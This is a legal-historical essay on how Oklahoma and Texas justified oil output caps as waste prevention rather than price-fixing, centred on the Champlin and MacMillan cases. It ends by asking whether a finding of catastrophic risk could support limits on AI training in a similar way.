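# Preventing waste or supporting prices: the legal case for oil output limits, and whether catastrophic risk could justify a limit on AI training

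## Why oil states limited output, and what the law then allowed

Prorationing is a government order that sets a total output for an oil field or a whole state and divides that total among the wells. Each field's or well's share is called its allowable. Oklahoma and Texas began to issue such orders regularly in the late 1920s, when newly discovered fields could yield far more oil than refiners would buy. Oklahoma was still prorating in 1975, when the political scientist Caster described the state's leading court case in *Champlin Refining Company v. Corporation Commission of the State of Oklahoma*. State officials defended the orders as conservation, since a field that produces too fast loses some of its oil for good. But a cap on output also holds up the price. American courts around 1930 allowed states to prevent waste, though in most trades they did not allow them to fix prices.

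The same kind of cap could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what judges thought its purpose was. In the summer of 1931, two federal courts ruled in opposite ways within two weeks on orders that had much the same effect in the fields. The court in Austin struck down an order that cut Alfred MacMillan's East Texas wells to 1,455 barrels a day, though they could produce 50,000. Circuit Judge Hutcheson (1931), in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas*, concluded that the state was propping up prices under a "thinly veiled pretense" of preventing physical waste, meaning oil or gas lost for good. The court in Guthrie, Oklahoma, upheld orders that held the Champlin Refining Company to about 6 percent of what its Oklahoma City wells could produce. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), accepting the finding that Oklahoma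 had acted to prevent waste and not to set a price. Differences between the two statutes explain part of the split. Oklahoma's treated output beyond market demand as waste, while Texas's excluded "economic waste", the loss of value in a glut.

### The rule of capture

Oil sits in porous rock under the pressure of gas or water. When someone drills, that pressure drives the oil towards the well, and some of it comes from under the neighbours' land. Early courts could not tell whose land a given barrel had come from. According to the law professor Norvell's *The History of Oil and Gas Conservation Legislation in Arkansas* (2015), they borrowed from the law on groundwater and wild animals and gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface, which is known as the rule of capture. A landowner whose oil was draining to a neighbour's well could not sue for it. A Pennsylvania court said in 1907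 that the remedy was to "go and do likewise", meaning to drill a well of one's own.

An invented example shows why this led neighbours to race. Suppose two owners share a pool that would yield 100 barrels if both pumped slowly, 80 if one raced and 60 if both did. If both pump slowly, each gets 50. If only one races, the racer gets 60 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 30. Each owner gets more by racing, whatever the other does (60 rather than 50, or 30 rather than 20), so both race, and 40 barrels that slow pumping would have recovered stay in the ground.

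In the Oklahoma City field, oil drained from the less active wells to the more active ones, according to the findings that the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in *Champlin*. An operator with no pipeline and no buyer had to pump at capacity anyway, or lose the oil to a neighbour who had both. Before the state intervened, such operators stored the surplus in surface tanks and lost much of it to seepage, rain, fire and evaporation. The race to pump also led to many unnecessary wells. Norvell cites an estimate that the East Texas field had 17,200 wells in 1965, when about 1,500 could have drained it. Resources for the Future, a research organisation, judged the oil left unrecoverable underground to be the most serious result for society, ahead of price swings.

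The law balanced the rule of capture with what lawyers call correlative rights, the right of each owner above a shared pool to a fair chance at the oil in it. In *Ohio Oil Co. v. Indiana* (1900), the Supreme Court reasoned that everyone who owns land above a pool has an equal right to take from it, so one owner's waste can destroy what belongs to the rest. A legislature could therefore act to prevent waste and secure a just distribution. This gave states a legal basis for regulating oil that they would not have had for shoes or groceries.

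### Who ordered the caps, and how they worked

In Oklahoma, the Corporation Commission, the state's utilities regulator, issued the orders under an act of 1915. Whenever full production from a pool would cause waste, the act limited each producer to a proportionate share of what the pool could yield without waste. The act counted production beyond "reasonable market demands" as waste, and the commission took this to mean it could limit output to what buyers would take.

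The statewide order of September 1928 shows the arithmetic. Rodgers (1931), in *Oil and Gas Legislation in Oklahoma*, reports that the commission put demand for Oklahoma oil at about 700,000 barrels a day and feared that production might pass 900,000. It allotted 425,000 barrels to the flush fields, the young ones still flowing strongly, and divided that figure by capacity:

field's allowable = 425,000 × (field's potential output ÷ potential output of all flush fields)

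A field with a tenth of the total potential was allowed to produce 42,500 barrels a day. If the field's own potential was 85,000, each lease in it could produce 50 percent of its potential. An umpire and his scouts measured the wells. Under the 1927 order for the Seminole field, a new well could flow freely for three days, and its output on the third day became its official potential.

In Texas, the Railroad Commission, which the legislature had created to regulate railway rates, received authority over oil and gas conservation in 1919. Texas had no prorationing statute. *The Regulation of Oil and Gas Production by the Railroad Commission of Texas* (Conreux, 1931) reports that the operators of a field would usually meet, draw up a plan and ask the commission to make it an official order. In 1930, at the request of two industry associations, the commission capped output for the whole state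 at 644,253 barrels a day. By the summer of 1931 the new East Texas field alone was producing some 600,000 barrels a day, and the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* gives a price of 6 cents a barrel against a production cost of about 80 cents. The legislature did not let the commission limit output to market demand until November 1932. A month later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. MacMillan* (1932), reversed Hutcheson's decree and ordered the suit dismissed.

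Owners still competed for larger shares of the oil under prorationing. Where quotas were set per well or by each well's potential, an owner could enlarge his share by drilling more wells. Marshall and Meyers (1933), in *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, called this method "a direct invitation to drill". Operators completed more than 5,000 new wells in East Texas during 1932, and between September 1931 and the end of 1932 the allowable output per well there fell from 225 barrels to about 30. Many owners with debts to service exceeded the limit and sold the excess as "hot oil" at discounts of up to half the posted price.

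### Why producers wanted a state order

Producers could earn less by selling more oil. By Rodgers's figures, Oklahoma producers received $413 million for 179 million barrels in 1926 and $363 million for 277 million barrels in 1927, a fall from about $2.31 a barrel to $1.31. The surplus also affected the market for years. TIME's *No Oil Compromise* reported that 675 million barrels of crude oil were in storage late in 1929, enough for about eight months.

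In 1929, oil operators agreed to hold that year's output to the 1928 level and asked the Federal Oil Conservation Board to approve. TIME reported Attorney General Mitchell's answer that the agreement would probably violate the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to combine in restraint of trade. According to TIME's *Conservation Roundabout*, Interior Secretary Wilbur, who headed the board, then suggested breaking the national agreement into state ones. Each state would legalise its own agreement, and compacts ratified by Congress would join the states. Texas also had criminal laws against private agreements to force up prices, and Hutcheson relied on them in *MacMillan*. He could not see how the commission had acquired power to pursue a policy that the legislature had made a crime for private parties.

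Even if a private agreement had been legal, nobody could have made the holdouts join. Operators at Seminole settled on a voluntary limit in 1927, but some refused to sign, and the Corporation Commission stepped in that August. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) found that oil firms managed to cooperate on their own only where fewer than five shared a pool. By June 1931 the Seminole area had 80 separate leaseholders and the Oklahoma City field had 53.

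A state order solved both problems, since it bound everyone and was not a contract between competitors. Some producers surely wanted a cartel and used the state to get one. Marshall and Meyers described prorationing as the industry's answer to excess capacity, and "conservation" as the constitutional ground on which courts upheld it. But support for the orders does not show that every producer wanted a cartel, because an owner who cared only about saving oil would have needed an order just as badly. Under the rule of capture, any owner who slowed down alone lost oil to the neighbours.

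### Police power, due process and prices

States issued such orders under the police power, their general power to restrict conduct and property for health, safety and welfare. The Fourteenth Amendment limited that power by forbidding states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges of the period applied this clause to the content of a law as well as to procedure, so a regulation could not be arbitrary and had to bear a real relation to a legitimate public end.

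Courts generally upheld measures against waste and danger in the oil fields. In *Walls v. Midland Carbon Co.* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on using natural gas to make carbon black near towns and large industrial plants. The process wasted the gas's heat value. A federal appeals court upheld a Texas rule, described by Conreux, against drilling within 300 feet of another well or 150 feet of a property line. Both rules cost owners money, but neither court treated that as decisive.

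States had less power over prices. In 1927 Tennessee required gasoline sellers to obtain permits and to charge only prices that the state had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Williams v. Standard Oil Co* (1929), holding that a state could fix prices only in a business "affected with a public interest". The phrase covered businesses whose owners had in effect devoted them to public use; the old example was a mill that ground grain for all comers. Tennessee pointed out that gasoline had become indispensable and that sales were enormous. The Court replied that the character of the business mattered, not its size, and that gasoline was an ordinary article of trade. Lawyers never found the test very clear, and a law-review note, *Nebbia v. New York and Business Affected with the Public Interest*, called it a "judicial incantation".

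The Court applied the same test to laws that kept competitors out. In 1925 Oklahoma began requiring a licence to sell ice, and its commission could refuse one where existing plants met the need. The New State Ice Company, which held a licence and had invested $500,000, sued to stop a man named Liebmann from building a rival plant without one. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) the Court sided with Liebmann. Justice Sutherland, who had also written the gasoline opinion, compared the ice trade to the grocer's or the shoemaker's and objected that the law shielded established firms from competition at the consumer's expense. He added that the case did not concern protecting natural resources, a remark that left room for the oil laws.

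Justice Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Stone. Brandeis thought the category of businesses "affected with a public interest" rested on a historical mistake, and that a state could regulate any business in any way reasonably required to protect the public. He wrote in the depth of the Depression, when "plans for proration" were already among the proposed cures for overcapacity across industry. His view might have let a state openly defend an output cap as a remedy for a glut, but under the majority's view it was much safer to defend the cap as a way to prevent waste.

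An output cap fell somewhere between a well-spacing rule and a price order. It set no price, and it left existing producers in business with a proportionate share, which is more than Liebmann got under the ice law. It also governed a common pool, which one owner could damage for everyone by producing too fast. But a cap set at the amount buyers will take at the going price has much of the effect of a price order, provided that producers obey it and other states do not make up the difference with their own oil.

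### Timeline, 1915 to 1934

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1915 | Oklahoma passes the act that defines waste and provides for prorationing | U.S. Supreme Court |
| 1915 | The Corporation Commission tries to restrict the Cushing field; a Tulsa court blocks it, and the state does very little more until 1926 | Rodgers |
| March 1919 | Texas gives its Railroad Commission power to make conservation rules | Conreux |
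| August 1927 | Almost continuous prorationing begins at Seminole | U.S. Supreme Court |
| January 1929 | The Supreme Court bars Tennessee from fixing gasoline prices | U.S. Supreme Court |
| August 1930 | The Railroad Commission begins its prorationing program in Texas | Hutcheson |
| July 1931 | A federal court strikes down the East Texas order | Hutcheson |
| August 1931 | A federal court upholds Oklahoma's orders | Caster |
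| August 1931 | The governors of both states send troops into the oil fields; Texas passes a new act that still forbids limits based on market demand | Texas State Library and Archives Commission |
| March 1932 | The Supreme Court strikes down Oklahoma's ice-licensing rule | Sutherland |
| May 1932 | The Supreme Court upholds Oklahoma's oil orders in *Champlin* | Caster |
| November 1932 | Texas allows limits based on market demand | Marshall and Meyers |
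| December 1932 | The Supreme Court orders the *MacMillan* suit dismissed | U.S. Supreme Court |
| 1934 | In *Nebbia v. New York* the Supreme Court abandons the special test for price control | *Nebbia v. New York and Business Affected with the Public Interest* |

### The comparison with AI training

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would also have a government limit how much private firms may produce. A training limit is a law or government order that forbids, suspends or caps the training of AI models above some threshold. The threshold is often an amount of training compute, the total calculation that goes into making a model from data, usually counted in arithmetic operations. The stated ground for the limit would be catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable chance of mass casualties or very large damage from a model. Like an oil cap, a training limit could also benefit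 firms already in the business by holding back their rivals. The question is whether a finding of catastrophic risk would support a training limit in court as a finding of waste supported the oil caps, and how a judge could tell a limit that guards against the danger from one that mainly protects frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of their day.

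## Physical waste, economic waste and market demand defined

The oil laws used "waste" for several kinds of loss. Lawyers divide physical waste into underground waste, when oil is left in the rock beyond recovery, and surface waste, when oil already brought up leaks away, burns or evaporates. Economic waste is a loss of value without a loss of oil. Some statutes also counted output above market demand as waste. That surplus does not always lead to physical waste, because it may be stored in a sound steel tank rather than in a pit, where it can leak or evaporate.

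### Why fast production strands oil

An oil pool is a body of sand or porous rock that contains oil. The California Supreme Court described one in a passage that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bandini Petroleum Co. v. Superior Court* (1931). The oil sits in the gaps between the sand grains, under layers of rock that form a gas-tight dome. Some natural gas collects at the top. The rest stays dissolved in the oil, as carbon dioxide does in a sealed bottle of soda water, and makes the oil thinner. When a well reaches the sand, the pressure around the well drops, and gas comes out of solution, expands and carries oil to the surface.

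Gas moves through sand more easily than oil does. If an operator lets a well flow wide open, much of the gas rushes out without lifting its share of the oil. Pressure then falls throughout the pool, leaving thicker oil with less gas to drive it. Eventually the wells stop flowing while most of the oil is still in the sand. An operator can then use pumps, but the oil in the Oklahoma City field lay more than 6,000 feet down, and lifting it artificially would have been very expensive, according to findings the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in *Champlin*. The California court estimated that producers recovered only 10 to 25 percent of the oil in a reservoir, depending partly on the rock and partly on how well they used the gas.

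Water can also strand oil. Many pools have salt water below or beside the oil, held back by the pressure in the pool. In the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio Oil Company v. Indiana (No. 1)* (1900), the state pleaded that owners should use only a fraction of each well's full flow, so that "back pressure" would keep salt water out of the rock. When pressure drops, the water moves in along the easiest channels and can cut off pockets of oil or drown a well before the sand around it is empty. A slow, uniform advance does less harm and can push oil towards the wells. In 1931 people still disputed how much slow production helped in a given field. Hutcheson, in *MacMillan*, acknowledged evidence that moderate withdrawals could delay the water and yield more oil, but he considered this largely speculation until someone had tested it in each field.

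Engineers measure how well a well uses its gas by the gas-oil ratio:

gas-oil ratio = cubic feet of gas produced ÷ barrels of oil produced

A low gas-oil ratio means that each cubic foot of gas lifts more oil. In the *Bandini* litigation, a trial court ordered producers in the Santa Fe Springs field near Los Angeles to keep every well at its "optimum gas-oil ratio", which it defined as the smallest amount of gas that the well could produce with each barrel of oil at that time. The optimum varies from well to well, and the California Supreme Court thought the legislature could not set one ratio for all wells without discriminating between owners.

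Noel Delporte, in a law-review note printed just before *The Regulation of Oil and Gas Production by the Railroad Commission*, reported that the state's Director of Natural Resources still used a single limit, treating any gas above 2,500 cubic feet per barrel of oil as unreasonable waste. Under that rule, a well that produced 1,000 barrels of oil and 4 million cubic feet of gas a day (invented figures) would waste 1.5 million cubic feet a day. The director's stated reason was that the extra gas added to a general surplus, which is a concern about the market rather than about lifting oil. The Santa Fe Springs order also mixed the two concerns. The court required the best ratio at each well and capped the field's gas output at roughly what existing outlets could use, about 285 million cubic feet a day.

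### The maximum efficient rate

The maximum efficient rate is the fastest rate at which owners can produce oil from a pool without reducing the total they eventually recover. According to Rathwell (1965), in *Constitutionality of the Prorationing Scheme in Alberta*, Alberta's conservation board gave each well a "maximum permissive rate", at which it could produce without damaging the pool or wasting its energy. The board could calculate a maximum efficient rate for the whole pool only after enough experience of production from it.

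A regulator facing a new field therefore has to act before anyone knows the figure, as Texas did in 1931. Hutcheson found that the Railroad Commission had fixed the East Texas allowable without testing how much oil the owners could safely withdraw. In his view, the order differed only in degree from one closing the wells altogether, and had the same relation to physical waste.

The maximum efficient rate also depends partly on economics, so even the strictest engineering definition of waste involves a judgement about what oil is worth saving. Producing below that rate may recover a little more oil, but the gain shrinks as production slows. Sychuk, in *Conservation*, quotes the petroleum engineer Stuart Buckley, who wrote that below some rate the extra oil may not repay the longer wait and the added operating costs. Sychuk also cites the observation that every oil operation involves some loss,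 so only closing all the wells would prevent physical waste completely. Alberta's board insisted that by "waste" it meant physical waste, but conceded that economic considerations help to decide when a physical loss counts as waste.

### Oil lost at the surface

Surface waste is much easier to see. Producers with more oil than they could ship stored it in open pits or in ponds behind banks of earth, where it could seep away, evaporate or catch fire. Rathwell adds that some producers who had no buyers let oil run over the countryside rather than leave it for their neighbours to drain.

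The Oklahoma City field could have produced a large surplus. In June 1931, according to the findings in *Champlin*, its 746 wells could produce nearly 3 million barrels a day, but the pipelines connected to it could carry only 316,000. Most of the leaseholders had no pipeline or refinery of their own. The Champlin company was better equipped and used no earthen storage, but the whole field at full flow would have filled its gas-tight steel tanks, which held about 645,000 barrels, in little more than five hours.

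An owner can cause underground waste without wasting any oil at the surface. Champlin lost none there and could use everything its wells produced. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that Champlin's full production would cause great physical waste, because it would use up gas pressure that the whole pool needed and push other owners to produce oil they could neither sell nor store properly.

### Economic waste and market demand

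Writers have used "economic waste" to mean different things. Hutcheson meant "the loss of market price because of market glut". Rathwell notes that the phrase can cover any loss of money but usually refers to unstable prices, badly allocated resources or unemployment. Sychuk applies it to the cost of drilling more wells than a field needs.

An unneeded well makes society poorer because it uses steel and labour that could have gone elsewhere. A fall in the oil price mainly moves money from producers to buyers. Society loses only if the cheap oil goes to uses worth less than its later value, or if low prices cause other damage, such as discouraging exploration. Sychuk gives the economist's definition of waste as any production that it would pay to postpone or forgo. Under that definition, physical waste is one kind of economic waste, and Sychuk reports a modern tendency to merge the two. Texas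 lawyers of the early 1930s could not merge them because their statute treated them differently.

The Texas legislature did not define "reasonable market demand," but the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1941) defined it as the oil reasonably needed for current consumption, plus a reasonable amount for storage and working stocks. Regulators estimated it in different ways. Alberta's board held a monthly hearing where buyers stated how much oil they would take, then added up the amounts. Oklahoma's Corporation Commission also compared national supply with demand. In a June 1930 order, it found that American wells could produce about 4.73 million barrels a day and that imports added 300,000, while domestic and export demand was 2.8 million. It also found that buyers would not store enough Oklahoma oil to absorb the state's surplus.

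Any estimate of market demand assumes a price, because buyers generally take more oil when it is cheaper. The 1941 definition does not specify a price. If a commission measures demand at today's price and caps output at that amount, the cap may help maintain the price, even if nobody on the commission intends that.

### The statutes compared

Oklahoma's 1915 act prohibited oil production that constituted waste. Besides its ordinary meaning, "waste" included "economic waste, underground waste, surface waste, and waste incident to" production beyond transport or marketing facilities or reasonable market demands. The act defined none of these terms. In *Champlin* the Supreme Court struck down a penalty for violating the act itself, partly because operators could not tell from them what conduct was illegal.

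The act's words "waste incident to" can be read narrowly, to cover only oil that escapes or spoils because of a surplus, or broadly, to cover every barrel produced above market demand. The Corporation Commission's view of its own powers fits the broad reading. But the Commission also found in its orders that oil would go to waste unless it imposed the limit, so the orders could be valid under the narrow reading too.

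Section 2 of the act went further. It forbade anyone to take oil from the ground when there was no demand for it at the well at its "actual value", which the act defined roughly as follows:

actual value = average U.S. retail value of the refined products − cost and reasonable profit of transporting, refining and marketing

Suppose the products of one barrel sold for $3.00 and the deduction was $1.80 (invented figures). The actual value would be $1.20. If buyers at the well offered only 35 cents, producers would have to leave the oil in the ground, so the rule works as a price floor. The commission never issued an order under section 2, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the section.

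Texas article 6014, as Hutcheson quoted it in 1931, also prohibited waste but added that "this shall not be construed to mean economic waste". Its list was more concrete than Oklahoma's and did not mention market demand. Besides waste in its ordinary sense and "underground waste", it covered gas escaping into the air beyond what drilling or operating a well required, and gas wells left to burn wastefully. It also covered the wasteful use of gas, unnecessary fire hazards, and the drowning with water of any layer that could produce oil or gas in paying quantities.

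According to *Stabilization* (Donoghue and Baker, 1933), the 1929 law already excluded economic waste. The act of August 1931 kept this exclusion, but the act of November 1932 dropped it and allowed limits based on market demand.

The official caption of the 1932 act, in the Texas Legislature's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933*, connects market demand to waste. The commission was to inquire into demand "to determine whether waste exists or is imminent". It also had to protect consumers' interests. It could not restrict marginal wells, and it could restrict a new field producing less than 10,000 barrels a day only to prevent waste.

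The Texas Legislature's current definition of waste, in *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 85.046*, lists earthen storage as surface waste. It separately lists production "in excess of transportation or market facilities or reasonable market demand". That item omits Oklahoma's phrase "waste incident to", so surplus output is itself waste in Texas, even if every barrel is stored safely in a tank.

For wells that produced only gas, the 1932 act set the allowable at the reasonable market demand "which can be produced without waste", in the words quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Canadian River Gas Co. v. Terrell* (1933). That phrase combines two ceilings, and the lower one binds:

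allowable = the smaller of market demand and the rate that causes no waste

If demand is the lower figure, the cap goes beyond what underground waste alone would require.

### Two reasons for letting states prevent waste

Four Supreme Court decisions between 1900 and 1931 established that states could prevent physical waste, and none of them was about the price of oil. The Court reasoned, with varying emphasis, that waste destroys a resource the public cannot replace and injures the other owners who draw on the same supply.

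*Ohio Oil* concerned an Indiana law that forbade owners to let gas escape for more than two days after striking it. The Ohio Oil Company used gas to lift oil from five wells, then released it. The company argued that no known machinery could produce the oil without letting the gas go, and that the oil was worth far more than the gas. Justice White replied that if landowners have no property in oil and gas until they bring them up, the law takes nothing from them. If they do have property in the common supply, he reasoned, the legislature must be able to protect it from an owner who would destroy it.

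The preamble to the Indiana law cited danger to life and property, and the company replied that its well was far from any house. White relied instead on the equal rights of the common owners. He also limited the state's power. A state may forbid all hunting because wild game belongs to the public, but the right to take oil and gas belongs to the landowners alone, so the state could not remove that right entirely without taking private property.

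*Stuart Lindsley v. Natural Carbonic Gas Company*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1911, concerned mineral water at Saratoga Springs, New York. The company pumped the water to collect and sell the carbonic gas in it, and let a large share of the water run off. New York's highest court had read the state's ban to cover pumping only if the supply extended under other people's land and the pumping was unreasonable or wasteful and injured those people. An owner whose land held the whole supply could pump freely. The Supreme Court accepted that reading and upheld the law, so wasteful pumping was illegal under it only if it injured neighbours.

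The U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to the public's interest in *Walls v. Midland Carbon Co.* (1920). The Midland company had spent $375,000 on a Wyoming factory that burned gas to make carbon black, a pigment for printing ink. The factory obtained 1¾ pounds of carbon black and a fifth of a gallon of gasoline from every 1,000 cubic feet of gas. According to the state, that much gas contained 33 to 40 pounds of carbon. The company answered that its products sold for more than the gas would as fuel.

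The Court held that Wyoming could prohibit the process anyway. By the company's own figures, the "wasteful" use was more profitable, so the ruling meant that a state could prevent physical waste even if owners earned less from the gas. Both reasons for preventing waste were present. Wells supplying the nearby town of Lovell tapped the same sand, and the Court also called natural gas "one of the resources of the state". Three justices dissented without giving reasons, including White, by then Chief Justice, and Van Devanter, who had written *Lindsley*. Perhaps they saw a difference between letting gas escape and turning it into a useful product.

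The Santa Fe Springs order in *Bandini* had cut the oil companies' gas production from about 57 million to 27 million cubic feet a day. The companies conceded that a state could protect neighbours from one another, but argued that it could not make owners save gas for the consuming public without compensation. A California appeals court also doubted that saving gas for the public could justify the law. The California Supreme Court accepted that justification, and wrote of the public's right to prevent the waste of "that which cannot be replaced". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on its face as a regulation of correlative rights and declined to decide more.

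By the time of *Champlin*, injury to co-owners was an established ground for limiting production. The earlier cases had also involved the public's interest in the resource, but the Court had not upheld a law on that interest alone in any of the four.

### One pool with three rates

A hypothetical pool shows how the cut in output from a single order can be divided among different kinds of waste. Its wells could produce 100,000 barrels a day, but its maximum efficient rate is 40,000, and buyers will take only 25,000 at the going price of $1 a barrel. The state sets the allowable at 25,000 barrels, which cuts potential output by 75,000.

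Preventing underground waste justifies 60,000 barrels of that cut, the difference between 100,000 and 40,000. The state could defend this part even if refiners wanted to buy every barrel. The owners could produce the other 15,000 barrels without reducing the total recovered from the pool, so the state needs a different reason to stop them, and whether it has one depends on where the oil would go.

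Suppose the price stays at $1 and the owners have empty steel tanks for 450,000 barrels. The surplus takes 30 days to fill them, and almost no oil escapes in that time. The 15,000 barrels produced each day above market demand are not yet physical waste. On the thirty-first day the owners start using earthen pits. If a fifth of the oil in the pits seeps away or evaporates, the field loses 3,000 barrels of each day's surplus, and the state now has physical waste to prevent.

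Suppose instead that the owners drop the price to 50 cents and buyers take all 40,000 barrels. The owners' income falls from $25,000 a day to $20,000, which is economic waste in Hutcheson's sense, but no oil is lost. A cap of 25,000 barrels would then prevent no more physical waste than a cap of 40,000, unless the low price caused oil to be lost later.

The statutes would treat these barrels differently:

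| Part of the output | Oklahoma, 1915 | Texas, July 1931 | Texas, after November 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 barrels above the efficient rate | Waste | Waste | Waste |
| 15,000 barrels going into leaking pits | Waste | Waste in its ordinary meaning | Waste |
| 15,000 barrels unsold but safe in tanks | Waste on the wide reading | Not waste | Above demand, so open to a cap |
| 15,000 barrels sold at 50 cents | Arguably "economic waste" | Excluded as economic waste | Depends on what demand is "reasonable" |

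Unsold oil becomes physical waste when safe storage runs out and the owners keep producing, as the rule of capture pushes them to do.

A state could ban earthen pits without limiting total output. That would prevent much of the surface waste, but owners with pipelines would keep producing and drain oil from the land of owners without them. To protect correlative rights, the state would still have to divide production among the wells, and the total might well end up close to what buyers and tanks could take.

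Supporters of market-demand limits also claimed that the limits saved oil underground. In Rathwell's summary, the economist Erich Zimmermann argued that a pool could be damaged even below its efficient rate, because engineers calculate that rate by assuming that all its wells are producing. If only the owners with buyers produced, the invented pool's 25,000 barrels might all come from one corner, and pressure there could collapse even though the total was well below 40,000. This is a good argument for spreading production evenly across a pool, but a weaker one for reducing the total.

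Another argument was that low prices make owners abandon weak wells early, leaving oil in the ground that those wells would have produced. This would be physical waste, but a cap prevents it only by keeping the price up, so on this argument conservation and price support are the same thing. Rathwell notes that critics regarded market-demand limits as simply a device to fix prices.

The evidence on how much oil the limits saved is thin. Sychuk quotes a 1952 estimate by the lawyer Robert Hardwicke that twenty years of state regulation had increased oil recovery by perhaps 50 percent. Hardwicke had represented one of the defendants in *MacMillan*, so he was hardly neutral. His figure also covers all state conservation rules, with no separate estimate for caps set at market demand.

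## How the Supreme Court reasoned in Champlin

Three courts upheld Oklahoma's output limits: the state supreme court in October 1930, a federal trial court in August 1931 and the U.S. Supreme Court in May 1932. In the first two courts, judges argued openly about whether the state was really trying to support the price of oil. The U.S. Supreme Court justices were unanimous and said much less about that question.

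### Julian v. Capshaw

The C. C. Julian Oil & Royalties Company said its new well on three town lots in Oklahoma City could produce 5,000 barrels a day. In the summer of 1930 the Corporation Commission restricted the field, and its umpire and a committee of operators then lowered each well's share to 8⅓ percent of its potential. They told Julian to keep the well shut for 65 days and then run it one day in twelve, an average of about 417 barrels a day. Julian objected that it had buyers for everything the well could produce.

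Five judges of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma upheld the act of 1915 in *C. C. Julian Oil & Royalties Co. v. Capshaw* (1930), a sixth agreed only with the result, and two dissented. Julian had asked for a writ of prohibition, which only stops an agency from acting outside its authority, so the court did not decide whether 8⅓ percent was a sensible figure. Special Justice Green, for the majority, reasoned that oil produced beyond what pipelines, buyers and proper storage could take would go to waste, and that the police power let the state prevent this. He did not rule on section 2, which barred producing oil when buyers would not pay its "actual value", and warned against assuming that the court would uphold it.

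The judges disagreed more about price. Justice Hunt, who voted with the majority, conceded that the orders might influence prices but called this "merely incidental". He even thought it commendable if the limits kept workers, producers and their lenders out of financial distress. Vice Chief Justice Lester, who agreed only with the result, warned that conservation laws must not be used to promote monopoly. Justice Riley, dissenting, called the act a "mere subterfuge" for controlling prices. He accepted that the state could prevent actual waste of oil, but not that it could restrict a lawful business because waste might follow.

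### Champlin's wells and the trial

H. H. Champlin was a banker in Enid, Oklahoma, who bought his first oil lease in 1916, at the age of 48, according to *Champlin Refining Company v. Corporation Commission of the State of Oklahoma*. By 1931 his company had a refinery that could process 15,000 barrels a day, about 470 miles of pipeline and more than 500 wholesale and retail gasoline stations. It had nine wells in the Oklahoma City field and nine at Seminole. The findings that the U.S. Supreme Court later adopted show how different the two fields were in June 1931:

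| | Oklahoma City | Greater Seminole |
|---|---|---|
| Producing wells | 746 | 2,141 |
| Potential output, barrels a day | 2,987,993 | 564,908 |
| Pipeline capacity, barrels a day | 316,000 | 468,200 |
| Pipeline capacity as a share of potential | 11 percent | 83 percent |

If Champlin's nine Oklahoma City wells were average for the field, they could have produced about 36,000 barrels a day, and the limit of about 6 percent allowed them about 2,200. Champlin wasted none of its own oil, but it had to buy from other producers to keep its refinery running.

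In the spring of 1931 the company exceeded its allowable. On May 28 the state's Attorney General sued to have a receiver, a court-appointed manager, take over its wells. The federal trial court stopped that suit in June and temporarily let Champlin produce up to 10,000 barrels a day.

The trial court ruled against Champlin in August by two votes to one. Cotteral and Phillips (1931), in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission*, reasoned that if Champlin took all the oil it could use, neighbours without pipelines or refineries would either lose oil to Champlin or produce a surplus that would go to waste. The two judges acknowledged that the limits might "indirectly tend to sustain" the price of oil, but thought this was not the law's main purpose and did not make the law invalid.

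District Judge Kennamer dissented. He called section 4 of the act, which limited each producer to a proportionate share, "a mere mask" for price-fixing. His best evidence was that the commission defended the limits partly as a way to save gas pressure but had never ordered producers to keep to an efficient gas-oil ratio. A lawyer said at the hearing, and nobody denied, that one Oklahoma City well was using more than 3 million cubic feet of gas for each barrel of oil, 1,200 times the limit that California's Director of Natural Resources applied. An agency worried mainly about gas pressure would surely have dealt with that well first.

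Kennamer also doubted that the act protected correlative rights. The act allocated production according to the capacity of each owner's wells and ignored acreage, so an owner with two 5,000-barrel wells on 5 acres could take as much as an owner with two such wells on 20 acres. It also told the commission to prevent unreasonable discrimination between one pool and another, although wells at Seminole were many miles from Oklahoma City and could not drain its oil. Kennamer concluded that the commission was sharing out a market. The majority answered that choosing the best method of preventing waste was the legislature's job, and that the court had only to ask whether the method was reasonable.

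### The argument for the cap

Champlin appealed, and the Supreme Court gave each side two hours for oral argument instead of the usual one. Justice Butler wrote the opinion. *Champlin Refining Company v. Corporation Commission of the State of Oklahoma* recounts that he was one of four conservative justices whom critics called the "Four Horsemen". Another was Sutherland, who wrote the gasoline and ice opinions. The Court upheld the oil limits even though these justices were generally hostile to economic regulation.

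Champlin claimed a right to take everything that would flow from its wells, as long as it wasted none and put it to commercial use. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim with an argument that can be set out in steps:

1. An owner above a common pool may take oil from it but has no absolute title to the oil in the ground, so the state may reasonably restrict the taking.
2. If Champlin let its wells flow fully, it would use up gas pressure and greatly reduce the amount of oil that the pool finally yielded.
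3. The other owners would have to produce faster too, in self-defence, and would use up still more pressure.
4. Many of them had no pipeline, proper storage or buyer, so large quantities of their oil would go to waste at the surface.
5. A rule that holds every producer to the same proportion removes the reason to race. Champlin had therefore not shown that the rule was not "reasonably calculated" to prevent waste.

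Butler left the first half of step 5 unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

In this argument, much of the harm comes from neighbouring producers. Champlin's nine wells were little more than 1 percent of the wells in the field and could hardly have exhausted its pressure on their own. Butler upheld limits on a careful producer largely because of what its production would drive others to do, which makes sense under the rule of capture.

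H. H. Champlin himself later found an advantage in proration. During the Second World War his company held 2,000 acres of leases in the new West Edmond field and urgently needed about sixty wells along its boundaries, but steel and labour were scarce. When a friend sympathised, Champlin replied that there was nothing to worry about, because proration would keep other companies from taking much of his oil before he could drill.

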